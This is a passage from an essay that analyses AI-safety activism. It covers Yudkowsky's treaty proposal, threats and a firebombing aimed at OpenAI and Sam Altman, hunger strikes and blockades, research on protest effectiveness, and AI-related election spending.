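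By the four questions, such a treaty would contain a threat, because the governments would control the harm and attach a demand to it. Yudkowsky does not threaten anyone by recommending the treaty, because he does not control the airstrikes. It is less clear whether the governments would have a right to carry out the threat. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a country that had never signed an AI treaty could also claim the Charter's protection. The Council could authorise strikes, but the United States and China can veto any resolution, and their companies build nearly all of the most powerful systems. The airstrike clause would therefore work mainly against smaller countries, and the United States and China would have to hold themselves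 to the treaty.

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

In an April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepted the libertarian point that all government rests on violence, but he thought ordinary people were right to distinguish a tax collector from a bandit. When a state works well, its violence comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn, so people who pay their taxes can expect not to be shot. This predictability is a reason to prefer law to private force, but it does not prove that any particular law is good, because unjust laws can be predictable too.

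Yudkowsky's proposed law would gather the specialised chips needed for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He wanted governments to state the threat bluntly, because wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will do. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he thought the great powers should say that it terrifies them and that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless it closes. He doubted that North Korea would retaliate with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, since its leaders probably know how that would end.

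Some people object that only a world tyranny could enforce such a ban. Yudkowsky replied that sceptics in the 1940s and 1950s had said the same about nuclear weapons, and that international inspection has slowed their spread for decades without a world dictatorship. The precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because governments built that system after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had shown everyone the danger, and no company was hoping to sell nuclear weapons to ordinary businesses.

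Yudkowsky argued that private violence could not achieve what state enforcement could. A company could build superintelligence in any country, so a ban has to work everywhere at once. If one executive died or one company closed, its researchers would join rivals, which would also buy its share of the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death. An airstrike on a rogue data centre, by contrast, would protect a ban that already covered all the others. He also expected attacks to reduce public sympathy for the movement. Some opponents of regulation had been taunting activists for not turning violent, and he told his readers that people who try to provoke a fight expect to gain from it.

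This reasoning depends heavily on attacks being futile, so it seems as though it would no longer apply if an attack might work. A desperate person could reply that even a few months' delay would give lawmakers time to act. Yudkowsky denies that he would approve of murder in that case. In a 2008 essay, he argued that people should not let good ends justify such means because they too easily convince themselves that their own case is the exception. That argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast about the AI industry.

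He also treats predictable force and state force as nearly the same, but some governments use violence capriciously. In the English Civil War, for example, Parliament claimed to be defending the law against the king. This objection doesn't justify firebombing, because the victims cannot foresee or avoid the attack. But it does mean that a treaty needs more justification than the fact that governments signed it.

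### How much force for how much certainty

Every law coerces somebody. A fine for pollution, for example, coerces polluters. The legal scholar Robert Hale pointed out in 1923 that even a supposedly free market depends on force, because the state protects property and enforces contracts. An AI company in a country with no AI laws still relies on the police to keep strangers out of its data centres. A critic who rejects a ban therefore has to argue that its purpose doesn't justify the amount of force involved, rather than object to all use of force.

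A government's use of force should not do more harm than it can reasonably be expected to prevent, but people disagree widely about how much it would prevent. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills 1 billion people. The expected death toll is 50 million. If leaving the data centre alone would raise the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, bombing it would save an expected 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If it would raise the chance by only a tenth of a point, bombing would save an expected 8 million, far fewer than it would be expected to kill. The break-even point is about 0.6 points, and nobody can measure the danger of a single data centre anywhere near that precisely.

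Governments have reasoned this way before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice-President Dick Cheney held that the United States should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. If a government permits itself to use force against small chances of enormous harm, both it and its enemies will find such chances in many places.

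Yudkowsky answers that certainty would come too late, because a superintelligence with hostile aims might hide them until nobody could stop it. This is a reason to act early, though not necessarily with bombs. Registering chips and inspecting data centres would do comparatively little harm if the danger proved imaginary, so these measures can be justified by weaker evidence than harsher penalties would need. Stop AI once proposed life imprisonment for anyone who broke a permanent cap on neural networks at 10^25 calculations, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Companies have already trained dozens of models above that level without causing human extinction.

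### The threat that closed OpenAI's offices

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay indoors. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes an internal message saying that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Someone had called the police shortly before 11 that morning, and a recording of police radio included an allegation that the man might have bought weapons. OpenAI told staff to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo.

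The man was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, which is known for blocking OpenAI's doors. Stop AI said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing non-violence. The group expelled him, alerted the police and warned security staff at the large AI companies. That Friday morning, members found his home unlocked and no sign of him. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest because of the missed hearing, not the alleged threat.

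Accounts of what he said differ. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said at the time that it knew of no specific threat. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish digest of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for non-violence. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article* quotes *The Atlantic* as calling his true intentions "impossible to know". He was still missing in July 2026. His earlier remarks suggest that fear of extinction was probably part of his motive, but Stop AI said the assault was about money.

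### The attacks of April 2026

At about 3:40 on the morning of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away, where, prosecutors say, he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press reported in *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) that California had charged him with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, for which he could face life in prison, and that he also faced federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty.

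According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that threatened Altman and encouraged others to pursue further targets. Prosecutors say it also listed names and addresses of AI executives. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example".

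The lawyer for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO says he was suffering from acute psychosis. His parents said his mental health problems were recent and he had never harmed anyone. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, though the defence was not seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and no court had yet ruled on his guilt or motive. It was also unclear whether he had acted alone. In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

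Two days after the firebomb, a passenger in a car fired a shot near Altman's home. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) presented both incidents as hostility to AI, but it gives no evidence of a motive for the shot. Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm and later released them. It is premature to count the shot as a second attack by AI's opponents.

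The previous week, someone fired about 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The motive was clearer in this case but had no apparent connection with extinction. Residents had opposed the project, and campaigns against data centres usually concern electricity, water and noise.

### What the safety groups did

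PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) quotes Stop AI's statement that "we do not condone any violence whatsoever". But he had been in touch with both groups. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. One from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator thought the message was ambiguous and warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

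On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. A moderator firmly told him it would, and he stopped posting. The groups' rules evidently kept his violent talk off their forums, but if the charges are true, they did not change his mind. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made peaceful organising more important because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly warned that without peaceful outlets, people with legitimate worries may act alone. That is plausible, but an organisation looking for recruits would also want to believe it.

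PauseAI US had taken precautions before either incident. Its volunteers sign an agreement to avoid violence, and organisers turn away placards that someone could misread as a threat, including any that show blood. After Kirchner disappeared, the group said that he and Guido Reichstadter had founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. It also disclosed that it had organised a protest with Kirchner in February 2024.

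### Extinction warnings as a cause of violence

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, argues that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous. If extinction is imminent, almost any sacrifice looks small. She found that Kirchner had said on a podcast in 2024 that "your criminal record doesn't matter" if everyone will soon be dead, and the podcast promoted the episode with his words "I'm willing to DIE for this". In December 2024, a year before OpenAI locked its doors, she had publicly asked whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber. After the firebombing she made the same charge against Yudkowsky, though she accepted that the process she described did not involve explicit calls for violence.

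Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* also blames dangerous rhetoric, but mainly from the AI companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had complained after the attack that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo recalled that in 2015 Altman had said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that he later signed the statement on extinction. By Lehane's reasoning, Altman, his own chief executive, would share the blame. Altman partly followed this reasoning when he suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have contributed to the attack, but he also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

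The warnings may well have given Moreno-Gama his reason and his target, since he wrote about extinction at length, but it is unclear whether they made him violent. Someone in a psychotic crisis might have fixated on a different danger, and neither his writings nor the charges show what he would have done if he had never heard of superintelligence. The Indianapolis shooting suggests that people can become violent about AI without being concerned about extinction. Sincere beliefs about mass death can still lead to murder. Tens of millions of Americans think that abortion kills children, and opponents of abortion have murdered at least 11 people in attacks on American clinics and their staff since the 1970s. Any one believer is very unlikely to kill, but the risk that someone in a large movement will do so is not zero.

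In experiments, Nathan Kalmoe (2014) gave Americans campaign messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. He measured attitudes rather than attacks, and he did not test warnings of danger. His result therefore gives more reason to worry about how some activists describe their opponents than about the claim that AI could kill everyone.

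The worst examples in Techdirt fit that description. In 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportionate to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI described OpenAI's work as "attempted murder". Unlike a scientist's estimate that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, these statements go beyond a warning, because they cast AI developers as murderers and, in Reichstadter's case, specify what they deserve.

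Advocates reply to Weiss-Blatt that a true warning does not justify murder. A doctor who says that smoking kills is not responsible if a patient's son shoots a tobacco executive, and the shooting would not make the doctor's claim any less true. Yudkowsky adds that no movement can prevent every disturbed person from acting in its name, and that if society stopped discussing any danger that might provoke such people, they would be deciding what everyone else may say. The reply is a sound defence of honest warnings, but it does not excuse a campaigner who exaggerates the danger, or who knows that a follower is talking about killing and tells nobody. Stop AI acted better than its rhetoric in November, when it reported its own co-founder to the police.

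### Violent and non-violent protest

Advocates who say that violence backfires can cite a good deal of research, though much of it concerns crowds rather than lone attackers. Nima Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then said how favourably they saw the cause or the protesters. Non-violent protest had a small positive effect, about *d* = 0.25. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). Violence did not win support in these experiments, but the interval includes zero, so they don't prove that it lost any. The experiments also measured opinion just after people read a description, so they cannot show whether violence frightens officials into concessions or keeps an issue in the news for months.

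Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of voting during and after the American civil rights movement, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent Black-led protests. Peaceful protest was especially effective at drawing sympathetic coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, whereas violence by protesters shifted coverage towards crime and disorder.

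Places where riots break out may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people vote. Wasow therefore used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors, so wet cities had less violence for a reason unrelated to their politics. By comparing wet and dry places, he estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points that November, probably enough to decide the election. The range is wide, and the method assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only by reducing the riots.

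Riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, both white and Black local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. Their result and Wasow's can both be right, since voters in Los Angeles may have seen the riot as an expression of grievance about conditions in their own city. Published research may also be biased toward finding that violence fails, because few scholars want to publish evidence that it works.

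Stop AI's members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. But these campaigns sought to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede, so they are poor models for passing an AI law. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) is closer to the case of a firebomb at an executive's house. He examined 28 groups that the American government had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they achieved 7 per cent of their policy aims, with the groups that mainly attacked civilians doing worst. These organisations could at least offer to stop in return for a concession. A lone attacker can't credibly make that offer on behalf of a movement that has disowned him, so a government has nothing to gain by giving in.

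## Hunger strikes, blockades and disrupted events

The activists who condemned the firebombing disagree about how far peaceful protest may go. Some only march and hold signs, while others chain doors, interrupt conferences or stop eating. These tactics put very different amounts of pressure on a company, and the public probably reacts to them differently.

### Three groups and their rules

PauseAI, which began in 2023, has a *Protesters Code of Conduct* that rules out violence and requires everyone who joins its demonstrations to respect police and bystanders and obey local laws. The code also asks protesters to talk about solutions more than doom. PauseAI is cautious partly for tactical reasons. It tells members they must be "extra careful to not look crazy" because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy. Some members wanted to go further. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting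 to put AI development on hold* (2024) quotes one who doubted that sit-ins would be too disruptive, because "we do what we have to". One of the group's leaders did not want to lead "a movement that isn't completely legal".

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI as capable as humans, and it practises civil disobedience. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. Morgan (2026) describes an early banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, who became the group's leader in autumn 2025, broadened the message because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

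The British group Pull the Plug interrupts events. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people would hear evidence and decide how companies may develop AI. In September 2026 one of the group's members stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and told the speakers that at best "the men handling this technology are completely incompetent". Staff removed her, but a clip of the protest drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Soon afterwards, members unfurled a banner at a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Emma, a bartender who filmed the dinner protest, said the point was to make executives "feel uncomfortable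 and get some answers".

*Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* reports that the protester at the conference also demanded to know where the transparency was. The question is awkward for the protester's group because its own backer is an anonymous person in the AI industry.

An interruption of this kind is a minor wrong to the organisers, who are entitled to hold a private event in peace. It is hardly a threat, because the harm is over before anyone could give in to a demand. It would become a threat if the group promised to disrupt every event a company attended until the company changed its policy.

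### A blockade goes to trial

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco office and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

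The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer expected her to serve seven days. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city.

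Stop AI had looked forward to putting the extinction threat before "a jury of normal people". Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. After the jury convicted her, Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". The verdict is poor evidence that Russell failed to persuade the jurors, because their job was to decide whether she had broken the law, and they could find his testimony alarming and still convict her.

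The blockade closely resembles the blocked doorway discussed earlier, a wrongful threat too weak to coerce a large company. Such a protest can break the law without being an attempt at force. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, in which protesters show their sincerity by accepting the legal consequences. Kaufmyn stood trial and said she would go on organising from jail. But Rawls was writing about clear injustices that ordinary appeals had failed to correct, and a sceptic would deny that building AI is such an injustice.

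Kaufmyn's group has since begun demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall because, she said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The group will have to persuade them, which is a different task from closing an entrance.

### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Guido Reichstadter, who had already left Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He asked the company to stop endangering lives, to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations, and to have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter for Amodei with a security guard and said he would continue until Amodei met him, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*.

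Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a second hunger strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He demanded that DeepMind stop if other companies stopped too. This condition answered the usual objection that less careful rivals would pull ahead. Trazzi fainted after about a week and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, continued for a time.

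Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days without a meeting. Morgan reported that neither company had responded, although *The Verge*, *Business Insider* and other outlets covered the strikes. Trazzi, who had wanted that attention, told *Transformer* that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and succeed in "actually being annoying".

### The marches of 2026

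In May 2024 about 20 people from PauseAI protested outside a government department in London, and a demonstration in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Many people came because of data centres or the future of creative work rather than extinction, and one illustrator had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". The march briefly stopped traffic and ended in small discussion groups that welcomed disagreement.

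The following month nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Futurism reported that they wanted Amodei to commit publicly to a pause. Trazzi, one of the organisers, claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

About 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, and police arrested several of them. Roughly three times as many gathered outside Anthropic in San Francisco, according to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). The New York protesters also wanted an end to wars and to the American immigration enforcement agency. The San Francisco protesters had a narrower demand, a ban on AI that builds the next AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke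 to the San Francisco crowd. In AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he said only political action would slow the companies down.

Hundreds of people also marched through London that month, and the three whom Anews quoted all talked about extinction or loss of control.

These marches were not coercive. They caused little harm beyond delaying some traffic, and companies have no right to be spared criticism. The marches were also too small to put much pressure on anyone. The February march drew roughly one in 30,000 of London's about 9 million inhabitants.

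### Bad press as leverage

On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable systems that can do the same. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) described supporters joining him on Thanksgiving around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Callender was on his tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on the strike on 2 December.

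TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) listed eight conditions, any one of which would end Callender's fast. The least demanding for Anthropic was to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Anthropic could instead stop all AI development and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could end the strike by ratifying such a treaty, or by using executive powers to halt self-improving AI in California or the whole country. The other four conditions required no action from Anthropic or governments. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new account of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set.

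He expected the strike to work through bad publicity. In Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he said it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days, and that he would then move on to OpenAI.

Callender's hunger strike is a threat in form, because he controls whether he eats and ties that choice to demands. But he was applying pressure rather than extorting, because bad press would not deprive Anthropic of anything it is entitled to, and adults generally have a right to refuse food. His health limits make the threat milder by giving the company some reason to expect that he will stop before he dies. The demands range from a label to the end of Anthropic's business, but an extravagant demand does not turn lawful pressure into extortion.

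### Conscience or coercion

People have argued for a century about whether hunger strikers coerce their opponents or appeal to their consciences. Mahatma Gandhi, whose fasts inspired Trazzi, thought it depended on the relationship between the two sides. In 1924 he wrote that one may fast only against "a lover", to reform him and not "to extort rights". He would not fast to reform General Dyer, the officer responsible for the Amritsar massacre, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy.

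Gandhi's own fasts did not always meet this standard. In 1932 he fasted against a British plan to give Dalits, then called untouchables, separate electorates. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave them up within days in return for more reserved seats. He had good reason to fear revenge attacks on Dalits if Gandhi died, and he later described the fast as "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people". Under Wertheimer's test of having no reasonable alternative, Ambedkar had a strong case that he was coerced, but Anthropic does not, because it can let a hunger striker sit outside for a month and lose very little, as it did in 2025.

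The political theorist Guy Aitchison defended hunger strikes in "Fragility as Strength" (2022) as a form of resistance open to people with little power. Such a defence can admit that a strike pressures its target, as long as the pressure is fair given how unequal the parties are. The defence suits prisoners, who may have no other means of protest, better than activists who can publish, vote and lobby. The activists would answer that they are powerless in the way that matters, because a few companies are making a decision about everyone's survival and ordinary politics is too slow to stop them.

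A hunger strike can seem unfair even when its target is free to refuse, for the reason White gave about threats of self-harm. If Callender died, some people would blame Anthropic for a choice he made. He might reply that Anthropic also exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

Reichstadter came closer to Gandhi's ideal. He was addressing a chief executive who had acknowledged the danger, and he told Sheremet the story of Abraham, who persuaded God to spare Sodom if it contained ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Callender relied more openly on damage to the company's reputation. But the two approaches overlap, because a hunger strike damages a company's reputation only if readers think the striker may have a point.

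A long fast is good evidence that the striker means what he says. It may impress sceptics who think people warn about AI for money or attention, although some will see it as another bid for attention. But it gives no new information to sceptics who doubt that AI could overpower anyone. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death without winning the political status they demanded from the British government. Their deaths brought the republican movement many new supporters, but mostly among Irish nationalists, who already shared much of its outlook.

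### Experiments on disruptive protest

In six experiments for "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff randomly assigned people to learn about moderate or extreme protests for the same cause, such as animal rights or opposition to abortion. They defined extreme protests as harmful to others or highly disruptive, with examples including blocking highways and vandalising property. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for the cause itself in five. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their previous politics. The dilemma is that these actions also attract publicity that moderate protests do not.

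A radical group can nevertheless help its more moderate allies. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which the conduct of radical groups changes support for moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what people read about another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group looked less radical by comparison and so won more support. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

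The two papers are compatible because the first measured support for the group that caused the disruption and the second measured support for a different group.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

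A rise of 2.6 points equals about 37 of the people surveyed. The study had no control group of Britons who had missed the news, and a United Nations climate conference took place that same month. People who followed climate news closely that week could have become more aware of one group and more favourable to the other without the first change causing the second. The study supports the experiments but would be weak evidence on its own.

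Some of its authors worked at Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements and published a report on AI activism in 2025. The report concluded that most AI safety advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and that social movements might be well suited to a technology that changes so quickly. One of its authors, Cathy Rogers, told Transformer that radicals can raise an issue's salience (how high people rank it among the problems they care about) but can also tarnish a whole movement, especially if they turn violent. Her example of success was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credited the group with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

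### What carries over to a small movement

Most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of 2022. Few could name any AI protest group, so they know of no moderate one that could look reasonable next to a blockade. Simpson and his colleagues avoided this problem by describing both a moderate and a radical group to their participants. Outside an experiment, someone who sees a clip of Stop AI chaining a door may conclude that people who worry about AI are like that. Legislators and company staff are more likely to know the difference between moderate and radical groups, so a radical flank effect is more plausible among them, but these studies did not test such people.

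The loss of support that Feinberg and his colleagues found does not depend on a movement's size. A small group's blockades should therefore also lose support among people who see them, but they reach fewer people and so do less damage. The finding may not apply to hunger strikes, which disrupt little and mainly harm the striker. The research also gives no reason to expect that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban will make PauseAI's call for a pause look moderate, since a radical agenda alone had no such effect.

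Disruption may also suit a small group better than a large one. Suppose a clip of an interrupted dinner reaches a million people, puts off 20,000 and persuades 200 to join Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members. An opinion survey would show a net loss of support, but the group would have grown by two-thirds. That may be a sensible trade while a movement is recruiting, but it is a bad one when the movement needs a majority to pass a law.

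### Confrontation and access

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by jacobjacob, records a 2023 debate about the value of protest between Elmore, who became executive director of PauseAI US, and Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could not think of a stronger slogan he fully endorsed. He felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. He also worried that people who object to technology in general would obscure the distinctive risk of advanced AI, which is that it might pursue its own aims instead of its users'.

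Elmore answered that a slogan can be vague without being false. "Pause AI" does not specify how long the pause should last or how governments would enforce it, but it conveys that the technology is dangerous and that stopping is possible. She wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that their systems are safe. She also thought that outsiders expect people who believe in a catastrophe to be protesting in the streets. By the end, Miles was convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one would improve matters, because political campaigns so often backfire.

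Other people in the movement worry about losing access to executives and officials. Insiders helped to get testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act, and safety researchers inside the companies have won computing power for their work, according to Transformer. Both groups depend on executives and officials who are willing to listen. If those people start to associate everyone who fears extinction with the protesters, as Leicht warns, they may stop meeting them. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, also fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill the movement with newcomers who misunderstand the problem badly enough to set it back. His example of a dispute between the two sides was how much water data centres use.

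Defenders of confrontation think this access is worth less than it seems. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI executive order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI law. Companies can also point to their safety researchers as proof of responsibility while they build more powerful systems. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US objects to sorting AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race.

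The American civil rights movement offers some evidence that radicals can help moderates as well as harm them. The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) found that white donors, including foundations and corporations, gave much more to moderate Black organisations as radical ones became more prominent in the 1960s. But those moderates were already well known and represented millions of people, whereas an AI company that dislikes the protesters outside can refuse to meet moderate safety advocates with few consequences.

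The two strategies can coexist if different people pursue them and outsiders can tell them apart. That is difficult in a community where someone may be a safety researcher one year and a hunger striker the next. PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking helps to keep the strategies distinct, but it exposes the group to Elmore's own point about the streets. Pho likewise noted a gap between the movement's apocalyptic warnings and its reluctance to take drastic measures. A sceptic may infer from this reluctance that members do not really believe what they say, but people who sincerely expected extinction would also have good reason not to chain a door if they had read that disruptive protests lose support.

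## Election money, sponsored videos and subpoenas

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, rich donors on both sides of the argument over AI regulation tried to unseat legislators. Protesters can rarely unseat a legislator, though they can embarrass an AI company.

### The Fairshake model

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry set up in 2023, showed how an industry can use one to influence legislation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how it raised a huge sum, punished candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and gave money to actual and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator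 Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee. Both lost. The advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a bill the industry wanted, though some of them would probably have done so anyway.

A fund like this can frighten far more legislators than it can afford to attack. Suppose it has $100 million and a damaging campaign costs $10 million, so it can attack ten people. If 200 members of Congress defy it, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being a target, but if only ten do, all ten can expect an attack. Each member therefore has more reason to be cautious when the others are cautious, and one conspicuous defeat can discourage people who were never named as targets.

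The method works best on subjects that few voters follow. A legislator can give way on an obscure financial rule without losing votes, but if a subject angers her constituents, she may fear them more than the advertisements.

### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. It has one arm for Democrats, called Think Big, and another for Republicans, called American Mission. The group said it had raised more than $140 million, but that evidently included money only promised. The writer Molly White, who runs the tracker Citation Needed, found $80.8 million in federal filings.

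Public First started a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and it has an arm for each party. Its associated non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

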